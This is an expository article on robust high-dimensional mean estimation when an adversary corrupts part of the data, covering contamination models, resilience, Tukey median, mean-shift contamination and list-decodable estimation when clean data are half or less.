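# Robust mean estimation under adversarial data corruption, and list-decodable learning when clean data are a minority

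## The problem, the adversary and the terms

Robust mean estimation means estimating the average of a population from a sample that somebody may have tampered with. The statistician expects a certain share of the data points to come from the distribution of interest but cannot tell which ones do. If the bad points are a minority, a good procedure can still return one accurate estimate. If they make up half of the data or more, no procedure is guaranteed to do that, but one can return a short list of candidates with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. Computer scientists call this weaker goal list-decodable mean estimation. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in their survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that bad data turn up in biological datasets, where outliers occur naturally, and in poisoning attacks on machine learning, where an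 attacker plants fake examples in a training set.

### Mean, spread and error

Each data point is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. A patient's file with 500 measurements is one point with d = 500. The mean μ is also a point in this space, and each of its coordinates is the average of the corresponding measurement over the whole population. The sample mean is the same average over the n observed points.

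Spread takes more than one number to describe, because data may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The variance in a direction v (an arrow of length 1) is the ordinary variance of the numbers obtained by projecting every point onto v. The covariance matrix Σ, a d × d table, gives this variance for every direction as vᵀΣv. Data have bounded covariance if the variance is at most a fixed number, usually 1, in every direction. This mild assumption allows lopsided data and occasional large values. A far stronger assumption is that the clean data follow the Gaussian distribution N(μ, I), the bell curve in d dimensions. Here I is the identity matrix, which means that every coordinate has variance 1 and varies independently of the rest.

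The error of an estimate is its Euclidean distance from μ, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. With n clean draws from N(μ, I), the squared error of the sample mean averages d/n (Anderson and Phillips, 2025, *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*), so the error is about √(d/n). For d = 500 and n = 50,000, that is 0.1.

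Most results in this field leave out constants. An error of O(ε) is at most some fixed multiple of ε, an error of Ω(ε) is at least some fixed multiple of ε, and Θ(ε) means both. These bounds describe how the error grows with ε, but the multiple might be 2 or 200, so they don't give the actual error on a given dataset.

Letters change from paper to paper (ε is the corrupted fraction in some and the error in others), so a fixed set helps:

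| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | clean fraction: the share of the data that comes from the distribution whose mean is sought |
| ε | corrupted fraction: the share the adversary controls, equal to 1 − α |
| r | error: the distance from the true mean to the estimate, or to the closest candidate in a list |
| d | dimension |
| n | sample size |
| L | list size: the number of candidates |
| t | moment degree: the highest power of the data whose average an algorithm uses |

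### What the adversary may do

Proofs assume an adversary because a guarantee that holds against the worst possible corruption also holds against carelessness, broken sensors and bad luck. Researchers still have to decide what the adversary may see and change, and two answers are most common.

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the gentler model in 1964. In Huber's model, the adversary chooses a noise distribution N before any data exist. Each data point is then drawn independently from the mixture (1 − ε)D + εN, so it comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from N with probability ε. The adversary can add bad points but cannot remove good ones, and knows nothing about the particular sample. Additive corruption is the broader term for corruption that adds points without removing any. The University of Washington lecture notes *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025)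 start from a version of additive corruption with fewer than εn bad points, which are otherwise arbitrary.

Under strong contamination, all n points are first drawn from D. The adversary then inspects the whole sample and replaces up to εn points of its choice with arbitrary points. It may know the algorithm that will run on the data, and it has unlimited computing power.

Strong contamination is the harder model for the learner, partly because the adversary can delete clean points. If the clean data come from a one-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1, the adversary can move the lowest tenth of the points to the mean of the others. The sample mean is then about 0.195 too high, and there are no outliers to find. Anderson and Phillips observed this effect in experiments, where removing clean points caused a steady, hard-to-avoid error in all the methods they compared.

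The strong adversary can also provably do whatever a blind one can. The proof uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose a blind adversary swaps D for some distribution P within total variation distance ε. There is always a way to draw from D and P jointly so that the two draws coincide with probability at least 1 − ε. An adversary who sees the clean sample can therefore replace only the points where the draws differ, roughly εn of them at most, and the result is exactly a sample from P. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) proved a precise version in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, in which the number of replaced points may vary at random. Huber's mixture always lies within ε of D, so an algorithm that withstands strong contamination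 also works in Huber's model, up to a slightly larger ε.

The converse fails, though by how much depends on the task. For the mean of a Gaussian, efficient algorithms reach error O(ε) in Huber's model, whereas the fast algorithms that withstand strong contamination have error O(ε√log(1/ε)), according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023). Better technique probably cannot remove the extra factor. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, a broad class that uses only approximate averages of the data, and that bound does not apply in Huber's model. Still, at ε = 0.1 the factor is only about 1.5. *Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (2026) describes inference against the fully adaptive adversary as significantly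 more challenging, and the gap can be larger for detection problems, such as deciding whether the mean of a Gaussian is zero or far from it. In a suitable range of parameters, n samples suffice for this problem if the adversary adds points without seeing the data. If the adversary sees the data first, the learner needs about n^(4/3), or 10,000 samples instead of 1,000.

That example comes from earlier work that Blanc and Valiant (2024) discuss in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*. They also prove a limit on how much seeing the sample helps an adversary. If an algorithm copes with a blind adversary, then the same algorithm, run on a random subsample of a larger dataset, copes with a sighted adversary who makes the same kind of change. The larger dataset needs a size polynomial in n, and their general bound grows as n⁴, which makes the result impractical for n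 = 1,000. The theorem also doesn't make the two models above equivalent. The blind counterpart of the strong contamination adversary may move D anywhere within total variation distance ε, so it can thin out clean data, which Huber's adversary cannot do.

The term "Huber contamination" can be confusing. *Robust Statistics*, lecture notes from an MIT course (Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang, 2026), gives it as another name for the strong model and ranks the additive mixture separately as the easiest case. When the term appears elsewhere, it helps to check whether the adversary can delete points.

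These corruption models apply even when nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose a statistician assumes that the data are Gaussian, but they come from a distribution within total variation distance ε of a Gaussian. By the joint-draw argument, the data look just like a Gaussian sample in which an adversary has replaced about an ε fraction of the points. An algorithm that is robust to strong contamination is therefore also robust to a slightly wrong model. This interpretation is as old as the field. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of the "approximate validity of a parametric model". The models allow a fraction of the data to be arbitrarily wrong but assume that the rest is intact. They therefore do not cover rounding every measurement to a whole number, which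 changes each value only slightly but puts the result at total variation distance 1 from any Gaussian.

### Why deleting distant points is not enough

A single corrupted point can make the error of the sample mean arbitrarily large. Moving one of 50,000 points by a distance M moves the mean by M/50,000, and the adversary can choose any M. Statisticians measure this sensitivity by the breakdown point, the corrupted fraction at which an estimator's worst-case error becomes unbounded. The breakdown point is effectively zero for the sample mean and one half for the median of numbers on a line.

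However, a point that far out is easy to detect, and deleting the points furthest from the rest before recomputing the mean removes the damage. This works fairly well in low dimension but fails in high dimension because of where the clean points lie.

The squared distance of a clean Gaussian point from μ is a sum of d squared deviations, each averaging 1, so the distance is close to √d. For d = 500, √d is 22.36, and the distances of individual points typically differ from it by only about 0.7. The clean points therefore lie in a thin shell around μ, with almost none near μ itself.

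Now give the adversary a tenth of the data, ε = 0.1, and let it place all its points close together at μ + √d·u, where u is one fixed direction. Each of them is 22.36 away from μ, like any clean point. A cut-off radius that spares the clean data spares the outliers too. But the clean points scatter in all directions and cancel out, while the outliers all pull the same way, and the sample mean lands near

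(1 − ε)μ + ε(μ + √d·u) = μ + ε√d·u.

The shift is ε√d = 0.1 × 22.36 ≈ 2.24, while the sample mean of 50,000 clean points was off by 0.1. More data will not reduce the shift, since it does not depend on n. More measurements per point increase it, and at d = 10,000 corrupting the same tenth of the data shifts the mean by 10. The adversary does not need to see the sample to do this, so the attack already works in Huber's model.

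If u points equally along all 500 coordinates, an outlier exceeds the mean by exactly 1, or one standard deviation, in every coordinate. On any given measurement, about a sixth of the clean points score higher than the outlier, so no single measurement looks odd.

Taking the median of each coordinate instead of the mean makes the estimate worse in this example. Each median is about 0.14 too high, and across 500 coordinates these errors combine to a distance of 3.1. Diakonikolas and Kane note that in general the coordinate-wise median can have error Ω(ε√d), as can the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of one half, so an estimator can have a high breakdown point and still be inaccurate. The goal is therefore a bound on r itself, preferably one that does not depend on d.

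Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the problem can be solved without finding every outlier. If the adversary had scattered its 5,000 points over the shell in random directions, they might have been impossible to tell from clean ones, but they would have largely cancelled out and shifted the mean by only about 0.03. To shift the mean substantially, the outliers must line up, which increases the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance along u rises from 1 to about 46. The filter, an algorithm from 2016, detects and removes this kind of excess.

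### Where the problem and its name come from

John Tukey studied sampling from contaminated distributions in 1960, and Huber's paper followed four years later. In the 1970s Tukey proposed a high-dimensional median whose error for Gaussian data does not grow with the dimension d, but computing it is NP-hard in general, and the known exact methods take time exponential in d. For decades, the estimators that could be computed efficiently had errors larger by a factor of √d. In 2016 two groups published polynomial-time algorithms that did better. Lai, Rao and Vempala, in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, reduced the dependence on dimension to √log d, and Diakonikolas and colleagues removed it for Gaussian data. The idea of answering with a list is older. In 2008 Balcan, Blum and Vempala, in *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions*, considered how to sort,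 for example, documents on baseball, football, theoretical computer science and AI into three groups. One can merge the two sports or the two computing topics, and the similarities between documents may not be enough to tell which is right, so they let the algorithm propose a few clusterings, at least one of which has low error. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, applied the idea to high-dimensional estimation when the clean fraction α is one half or less.

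The word "decodable" comes from coding theory. An error-correcting code is a set of permitted words, chosen to differ from each other in many positions so that a receiver can correct some errors by picking the permitted word nearest to what arrived. Suppose the only permitted words are 000000 and 111111. If 000100 arrives, the sender almost certainly sent 000000. If 000111 arrives, either word would require three errors, so no rule for picking one can be right whichever word was sent. Peter Elias suggested in the 1950s that the receiver should then return a list of every permitted word close enough to have been sent. This is useful as long as few permitted words lie near any received word, and outside knowledge may later identify the right word on the list.

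In mean estimation, the corrupted sample corresponds to the received word and the possible means correspond to the permitted words. The analogy is inexact because engineers design a code so that its words lie far apart, whereas the possible means fill all of d-dimensional space. A list of L candidates can therefore only be expected to contain a point within some distance r of μ, so a guarantee has to state both L and r.

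## The best accuracy of a single estimate when most data are clean

If computing time is unlimited and the corrupted fraction ε is well below one half, the best possible accuracy depends on what the statistician knows about the clean data.

Without assumptions about the clean data, no estimator can guarantee a bounded error, even when only 1% of the data are corrupted. Suppose 99% of the observed numbers equal 0 and the other 1% equal some large number M. An adversary may have planted every M, in which case the clean data are all 0 and so is their mean. Or the data may be uncorrupted and come from a distribution that takes the value M with probability 1%, so that its mean is M/100. The data look the same in both cases, and M can be arbitrarily large. At the other extreme, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, the clean data may consist of a single repeated value, and a majority vote then finds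 the mean exactly for any corrupted fraction ε below one half.

Corruption can also make an easy estimation problem impossible. In an example from Diakonikolas and Kane, each possible clean distribution has a mean x that is also drawn as a value with probability ε, while no other value occurs twice. With clean data, the statistician can find the mean by waiting for a value to repeat. An adversary who controls an ε fraction of the sample can overwrite every copy of x, which erases all information about the mean.

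In both examples a small part of the clean data determines where the mean lies. A useful assumption has to rule this out.

### Resilience

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, turned this requirement into a definition. A set S of points is resilient around a centre μ, with radius ρ and deletion fraction β, if every subset T that keeps at least (1 − β)|S| of the points satisfies

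‖ (1/|T|) Σ_{i∈T} (x_i − μ) ‖ ≤ ρ.

Here |S| and |T| are the numbers of points in the two sets, and the double bars denote Euclidean length. The condition means that after deleting any set of at most a β fraction of the points in S, the mean of the rest is within ρ of μ.

Resilience guarantees an accurate estimate. Steinhardt and colleagues proved this with a counting argument for an adversary who only adds points, and the University of Washington's *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) extends it to strong contamination. As an example, with n = 1,000 original points and ε = 0.1, we assume that these points are resilient around μ with radius ρ and deletion fraction 2ε = 0.2.

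1. The adversary replaces 100 points, which leaves a set S of 900 clean ones. Any 800 or more points of S also make up at least 80% of the original sample, so their mean lies within ρ of μ.
2. The statistician searches the observed data for a set S′ of 900 points and a centre μ′ such that every subset of at least 800 points of S′ has its mean within ρ of μ′. Such a set exists, because S with the centre μ passes this test. The search may turn up a different set, which may include corrupted points.
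3. S and S′ each contain 900 of the same 1,000 observed points, so they have at least 900 + 900 − 1,000 = 800 points in common.
4. The mean of these common points lies within ρ of μ by step 1 and within ρ of μ′ by step 2. The distance between μ and μ′ is therefore at most 2ρ, and the statistician reports μ′.

For general n and ε, the two sets have (1 − ε)n points each and share at least (1 − 2ε)n. We don't need to identify the outliers. Up to 100 of them may remain in S′, but they cannot have moved its centre far, because S′ passed the test. However, an exhaustive search for S′ may have to check roughly 10¹⁴⁰ subsets, the number of ways to choose 900 points out of 1,000.

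### Bounded covariance: an error of order √ε

The remaining question is how large ρ is for realistic data. Suppose that the clean distribution has variance at most 1 in every direction. Fix a direction v and let Z be the deviation of a clean point from μ along v, so that Z has mean 0 and variance at most 1. Now delete a part B of the distribution with total probability β, and write 1_B for the variable that equals 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. Because Z averages zero overall, what remains has mean −E[Z·1_B]/(1 − β) along v. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the numerator:

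|E[Z·1_B]| ≤ √E[Z²] · √E[1_B] ≤ √β.

The mean therefore moves by at most ρ = √β/(1 − β) in any direction. With β = 2ε, the counting argument gives an error of at most 2√(2ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is O(√ε). Apart from sampling error, this bound is 1.12 for ε = 0.1 and 0.29 for ε = 0.01. It does not depend on the dimension, unlike the error of the sample mean under the previous section's attack, which grew with the dimension.

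A finite sample from a distribution with bounded covariance can contain a few extreme clean points. To handle them, Steinhardt and colleagues show that a large subset of the sample is resilient and count the remaining points as corrupted. For clean data, the sampling error √(d/n) falls to √ε at n = d/ε, which is 5,000 points for d = 500 and ε = 0.1. In December 2025, the University of Washington's *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* reported that the best known requirement for corrupted data was larger by a logarithmic factor.

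No other method can improve on an error of √ε by more than a constant factor. Hopkins and colleagues show this by comparing two clean distributions on a line. One always takes the value 0. The other takes the value 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so its mean is ε · (1/√ε) = √ε and its variance is 1 − ε, which is within the limit. For ε = 0.01, the second distribution takes the value 10 with probability 1% and has mean 0.1. If the clean data are all 0, an adversary can change 1% of them to 10, and the result looks like an untouched sample from the second distribution. The two means differ by 0.1, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. At 1% corruption, the best guaranteed error with unlimited data therefore lies between 0.05 and 0.29.

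The same reasoning shows that some form of resilience is necessary. An adversary who can both add and delete points can make any two distributions within total variation distance 2ε indistinguishable by turning each into an equal mixture of the two. Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* concludes that if deleting a 2ε fraction of a clean distribution moves its mean by η, and the remaining distribution could itself have been the clean one, then no estimator can guarantee an error below η/2. Since the counting argument guarantees an error of at most 2ρ, resilience determines the best possible error to within a factor of about four in such cases.

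### Gaussian data: an error of order ε

The condition about the thinned distribution matters for Gaussian data. Deleting the top 2% of a one-dimensional bell curve with variance 1 lowers its mean by about 0.05. The University of Washington's *Introduction to list-decodable learning* (2025) reports that the radius in general grows like ε√log(1/ε), so the counting argument gives an error of O(ε√log(1/ε)). This is the best possible rate if the statistician knows only that the tails are as thin as a Gaussian's. A statistician who knows that the clean data are exactly N(μ, I) can get the error down to O(ε) by using the fact that a bell curve missing its top 2% is no longer a bell curve.

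No estimator can guarantee an error smaller than order ε, because two Gaussians with nearby means overlap almost completely. If both have unit variance and their means are a small distance c apart, their total variation distance is about 0.4c. A strong adversary can make the corrupted distributions identical if this distance is at most 2ε, which allows c to be as large as about 5ε. With the means that far apart, any estimate is off by at least about 2.5ε for one of the two Gaussians. For ε = 0.1, the exact calculation gives a lower bound of 0.25 on the worst-case error. In Huber's model the adversary can only add data, so it adds to each Gaussian what the other has in excess, and the bound is 0.14. A larger sample does not help in either model, because the corrupted distributions are identical.

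In one dimension, the ordinary median reaches these limits. A strong adversary with ε = 0.1 does the most damage by moving a tenth of the points from the left to far out on the right. The median is then at the 60th percentile of the clean data, which is 0.25 above μ.

The median that Tukey proposed for higher dimensions works by looking at the data from every direction. Take a candidate point η and cut the space in two with a flat boundary through η. Count the fraction of the data on one side, and repeat for every possible orientation of the boundary. The smallest fraction found is the depth of η:

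depth(η) = min over directions v of the fraction of points x with v·(x − η) ≥ 0.

A point on the edge of the cloud has depth near 0, and a point in the middle of a symmetric cloud has depth near 1/2. The Tukey median is the deepest point, which in one dimension is the ordinary median.

The proof that it works for N(μ, I) takes only a few lines if the sample is large. Every boundary through μ has half of the clean data on each side, and the adversary can remove at most an ε fraction, so μ has depth at least 1/2 − ε. Now take a point η at distance s from μ and place the boundary through η at right angles to the line that joins them. The far side contains a fraction Φ(−s) of the clean data, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and the adversary can add at most ε. So η has depth at most Φ(−s) + ε. It can be the deepest point only if Φ(−s) + ε ≥ 1/2 − ε, which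 means

s ≤ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 2ε).

For small ε this is about 5ε, twice the lower limit, and for ε = 0.1 it is 0.52. If the adversary can only add points, a similar calculation gives 0.28. The attack in 500 dimensions only added points, and there the sample mean was off by 2.24 and the coordinate-wise median by 3.1. Reducing the sampling error to the order of ε as well requires n to be about d/ε², or 50,000 in that example.

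The Tukey median tolerates less corruption than the coordinate-wise median before it fails completely. In *When does the Tukey Median work?*, Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) studied its breakdown point, the fraction of corruption at which it fails, for distributions that are symmetric in every direction. The breakdown point is 1/3 in two or more dimensions if the adversary can only add points, and 1/4 in three or more if it can also delete clean points. In their example for 1/4, the clean data are spread equally over the four corners of a square. The adversary lifts the points at one corner high above the square, forming a tetrahedron. Every location inside the tetrahedron then has depth 1/4, so the deepest point may be anywhere up to the raised corner. Zhu and colleagues also show that an estimator that looks for the symmetric distribution closest to the data has a breakdown point of 1/2.

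The larger drawback is the computing time. Another way to get an error of O(ε) is to take the ordinary median along about 2^{O(d)} directions and find a point consistent with all of them, but this is also impractically slow for d = 500. Later sections cover faster methods.

The table lists the best possible error under each assumption, omitting constant factors. A bounded t-th moment means that, along any direction, the t-th power of a clean point's distance from μ averages at most 1.

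| What the statistician knows about the clean data | Best error | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | unbounded | unbounded |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.1 |
| Bounded t-th moment | ε^(1−1/t) | 0.032 for t = 4 |
| Tails as thin as a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 |
| Exactly N(μ, I) | ε | 0.01 |
| A single repeated value | 0 | 0 |

The rate ε can also hold when the clean data are not Gaussian. Peng, Prasadan and Neykov (2026), in *Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise*, proved that under strong contamination the best squared error is of order ε when only a bound on the variance is known, which agrees with the √ε rate above. If the clean distribution is also symmetric, or if its shape is known, the best squared error is of order ε², as for Gaussians, even with heavy tails. These results require ε to be below some constant and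 the sample to be large enough. Symmetry helps because it rules out the √ε example, in which the rare value lies on one side only.

### When the adversary can only move centres

These limits all assume that a corrupted point can take any value. Several recent papers study a weaker adversary that can only shift points. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) defines this model for Gaussian data. The adversary first chooses a centre z_i for each data point. Point i then comes from N(μ, I) with probability 1 − ε and from N(z_i, I) with probability ε. The centres can be anywhere, but the adversary cannot control a corrupted point's random scatter around its centre, which has the same distribution as a clean point's scatter around μ.

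This is a natural model for large-scale testing, such as genetic studies that produce one test score for each of many genetic variants (Kotekal and Gao, 2024, *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*). Scores of variants with no effect scatter around a common centre, and the other scores are shifted by unknown amounts. In theory the centre is 0, but correlations between the tests can move it, so researchers may need to estimate it from the data.

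The clean points must still be a majority. The main theorem of the 2025 paper covers corrupted fractions up to 0.49, and an extension covers any fixed fraction below one half. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that the corrupted fraction is below one half. Kotekal and Gao allow fewer than half of the points to be shifted.

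Within that range, more data can drive the error to zero, which is impossible in Huber's model. The reason is that every observation is now a centre plus independent noise from a known distribution, and the statistician can cancel the effect of the noise. In one dimension, the tool for this is the characteristic function, the average of e^{iωX} over the data X for each frequency ω. For a centre plus independent noise, it is a product:

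E[e^{iωX}] = φ(ω) · [(1 − ε)e^{iωμ} + ε·q(ω)].

Here φ is the characteristic function of the noise, and q(ω) is the average of e^{iωz} over the adversary's centres z, so |q(ω)| ≤ 1. Unlimited data determine the left-hand side. Dividing it by φ(ω) leaves the bracketed term, which depends only on the centres.

A short argument based on Kotekal and Gao's proof shows that the bracket determines μ. Suppose that a different mean μ′, with other shifted centres and their average q′, produced the same bracket. Then

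(1 − ε)(e^{iωμ} − e^{iωμ′}) = ε(q′(ω) − q(ω))

at every frequency. The right-hand side is never larger than 2ε. But at ω = π/(μ − μ′) the two waves on the left are exactly opposite, so the left-hand side has size 2(1 − ε). The two sides can be equal only if ε is at least one half.

Merging two bell curves does not work here, because the adversary would have to add noise whose density is exactly zero on one side of a point, and a mixture of bell curves has positive density everywhere.

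Gaussian noise, for which φ(ω) = e^{−ω²/2}, requires a very large number of samples. To distinguish two means at distance r, the statistician has to look at frequencies of order 1/r, where φ has shrunk to e^{−c/r²} for some constant c. The sampling error of the average is about 1/√n, which is much larger than e^{−c/r²} unless n is exponentially large in 1/r². According to the 2025 paper, about d · 2^{O(1/r²)} samples are enough, and even in one dimension 2^{Ω(1/r²)} are necessary when ε is a constant such as 0.49. The paper also gives the first algorithm for high dimensions that runs in time polynomial in n and d. The 2026 paper refines the exponent to order (ε/r)². Halving the error r multiplies this exponent by four, so where the exponential factor dominates, a requirement of a million samples becomes 10²⁴.

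This gains little in practice, as Kotekal and Gao's exact rates show. For ε between 1/√n and 1/4, the best error in one dimension is of order ε/√log(eε²n), compared with ε in Huber's model. With ε = 0.1 and a million points, the denominator is 3.2. A million times as much data raises it to 4.9, which reduces the error by only about a third.

Some other kinds of noise take far fewer samples to cancel, because their characteristic functions shrink more slowly. At ω = 10 the Gaussian factor is about 2 × 10⁻²², whereas that of the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at its centre, is about 0.02. The 2026 paper puts the number of samples needed for Laplace noise at about dε²/r⁴, up to logarithmic factors. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for noise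 of this type but takes time exponential in d for Gaussian noise. For some distributions the error cannot reach zero. If φ is exactly zero above some frequency, the data contain no information at those frequencies, so means that are too close together remain indistinguishable.

The gain over Huber's model also depends on knowing the exact shape of the noise, and on the corrupted points having that same noise. A sensor stuck at one reading does not fit the model, nor does an attacker who plants fake points in a tight cluster. The limit of order ε still applies to that kind of corruption.

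Even when corruption only shifts points, a bare majority of clean points is not enough for the error to go to zero. Kotekal and Gao prove that clean points must outnumber shifted ones by a margin that grows faster than √n. If exactly half of the points have shifted to one other centre, the data form two equally large groups, and nothing in them indicates which is clean.

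## Why a single estimate fails when half or more of the data may be corrupted

The guarantees so far require more than half of the data to be clean. Otherwise, no method can guarantee a single accurate estimate, even with unlimited data and computing time.

Suppose that half of the data come from N(μ, I) and the other half from N(−μ, I), an example from the University of Washington lecture notes. Either half could be the clean one. If it is the first, the true mean is μ and an adversary produced the second half. If it is the second, the true mean is −μ and the adversary produced the first. The data have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so an estimator that returns the point a for a given dataset returns it whichever half is clean. By the triangle inequality,

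‖a − μ‖ + ‖a + μ‖ ≥ 2‖μ‖,

so a is wrong by at least ‖μ‖ in one of the two cases, which is half the distance between the two centres. If the centres are 2,000 apart, the error is at least 1,000 in one case. The adversary can move the centres as far apart as it likes, so no finite error bound can hold.

Both of the main adversaries can create this situation. In Huber's model, the adversary chooses N(−μ, I) as its noise distribution. Under strong contamination, it replaces a random half of the clean points with draws from the other Gaussian. Hopkins and colleagues note that the same replacement works for any two distributions with well-separated means. An adversary who controls 70% of the data can produce the same half-and-half dataset by using 50% of the data for the false cluster and making the remaining 20% look like clean points.

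It does not help to randomise the answer, for example by tossing a coin to choose between the two centres, because the estimator's answers would still have the same distribution in both cases. No answer is closer than ‖μ‖ to both centres, so the probabilities of landing closer than ‖μ‖ to μ and to −μ add up to at most 1. In at least one of the two cases, the estimator therefore succeeds at most half the time. More data do not help either. With a larger sample, the estimator can locate the two clusters more precisely, but it gets no further information about which of them is clean.

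The adversary can create more clusters when the clean fraction α is smaller. For α = 1/k, the lecture notes put an equal share of the data around each of the points μ, 2μ, …, kμ. If α = 0.1 and neighbouring centres are 1,000 apart, the ten centres are equally good answers and span a distance of 9,000. The midpoint is wrong by 4,500 if the clean cluster is at either end, and a random choice among the centres is right one time in ten. A list of all ten centres always contains a good answer, but a shorter list can miss the clean cluster.

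### Consistent means

A consistent mean is a value that could be the true mean, because an α fraction of the observed data could have come from the clean distribution centred there. For a very large sample with density D′, the condition is

α·D_m(x) ≤ D′(x) at every point x,

where D_m is the clean density centred at m. If this holds, the remainder D′ − αD_m is never negative and has total mass 1 − α, so an adversary could have added exactly that. If it fails at some x, the clean data alone would put more points near x than the sample contains, which rules m out. In the example with ten clusters, all ten centres are consistent.

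When the adversary can only add points, the true mean is always consistent with the data, but it cannot be distinguished from the other consistent means from the data alone. A single estimate can therefore be wrong by at least half the distance between any two of these means. For Gaussian data, that distance is bounded as long as the clean points are a majority, but it grows as the majority shrinks.

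### How the error grows as the corrupted fraction approaches one half

Take two Gaussians with densities D₁ and D₂ and an adversary who can only add points. Both centres are consistent if D′ is at least (1 − ε)D₁ and at least (1 − ε)D₂ everywhere. The lowest curve with this property is (1 − ε)·max(D₁, D₂). The area under max(D₁, D₂) is 1 + TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two Gaussians, because the curve covers all of D₁ plus the part of D₂ that rises above it. Since the area under a density is 1, a suitable D′ exists exactly when (1 − ε)(1 + TV) ≤ 1, or

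TV ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) uses this threshold to derive a lower bound that also applies to problems other than mean estimation. The threshold reaches 1 at ε = 1/2. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so any two Gaussians can then produce the same corrupted data.

If the covariance is I and the centres are a distance s apart, the total variation distance is 2Φ(s/2) − 1, with Φ as before. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives the largest s that the adversary can hide. The unavoidable error is half of that:

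r = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

For ε = 0.4, the fraction in the formula is 1/1.2 = 0.833, so r ≈ 0.97, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. An adversary who can also delete points can make two distributions indistinguishable if their total variation distance is at most 2ε, which changes the formula to r = Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε). The table shows the unavoidable error for Gaussian data, even with an unlimited sample.

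| Corrupted fraction ε | Adversary only adds points | Adversary adds and deletes points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2.33 |
| 0.499 | 2.88 | 3.09 |
| 0.5 | unbounded | unbounded |

The error grows slowly until the corrupted fraction ε is just below one half. With 50.1% clean data, it is still about three standard deviations. Near one half, it grows like √log(1/(1 − 2ε)), a rate Kotekal and Gao derive for Huber's model. The growth is slow because the two Gaussians must still overlap a little, and their overlap shrinks quickly as they move apart.

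*Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) gives the formula for the first column as the largest possible error of the one-dimensional median. It credits Huber's 1964 paper with showing that no other estimator does better among those that shift by the same amount as the data. In two or more dimensions, the largest error of the Tukey median is Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε))) if the adversary only adds points. This is 1.47 at ε = 0.3 and infinite at the Tukey median's breakdown point of 1/3, where the unavoidable error is 0.67. But the slow method of taking the median along every direction works for ε up to one half. Each median is within r of the true mean's projection, so any point whose projections are all within r of the corresponding medians is within 2r of μ.

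Under the weaker assumption of bounded covariance, the error grows much faster. For example, let ε = 0.49, and suppose 2% of the clean values are 0 and the other 98% are 7.14, which gives a mean of 7 and a variance of 1. The adversary changes half of the large values to −7.14. The result is symmetric around 0, so the true mean could just as well be −7, and any estimate is off by at least 7 in one of the two cases. The same construction gives an unavoidable error of √(2ε/(1 − 2ε)) for any ε below one half, which is 2 at ε = 0.4 and about 22 at ε = 0.499.

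Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can match this growth. They used sum-of-squares, a technique that turns certain proofs about polynomials into algorithms. Their central argument uses the overlap between two possible clean datasets. If each agrees with at least 51% of the observed points, they share at least 2% of the points. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as for resilience, the mean of the shared 2% lies within 1/√0.02 ≈ 7.1 of the mean of either dataset, so the two means are at most about 14 apart. Earlier proofs used the points that the datasets do not share, which works well when there are few such points but less well when they make up 98% of the data.

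Apart from sampling error, the algorithm's error is at most √(8ε/(1 − 2ε)), exactly twice the lower bound from the example. Earlier fast algorithms also worked for every ε below one half, but their error bounds grew at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.49, 1/(1 − 2ε) is 50, while 1/√(1 − 2ε) is about 7.

Stronger assumptions slow the growth. If the t-th moments are bounded in a form the algorithm can verify, the error grows like (1 − 2ε)^(−1/t). For Gaussian data, Chen and colleagues reach the optimal order √log(1/(1 − 2ε)), but the required sample size and running time increase as ε approaches one half. The sample size is a power of d whose exponent is proportional to log(1/(1 − 2ε)). The only estimator previously known to reach this error was too slow for practical use and worked under a slightly weaker form of corruption.

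In October 2026, Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point under Constraints*, determined how the best possible error depends on the sample size as well. For Gaussian data under strong contamination, it is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

√(d/(n(1 − 2ε))) and ε√log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

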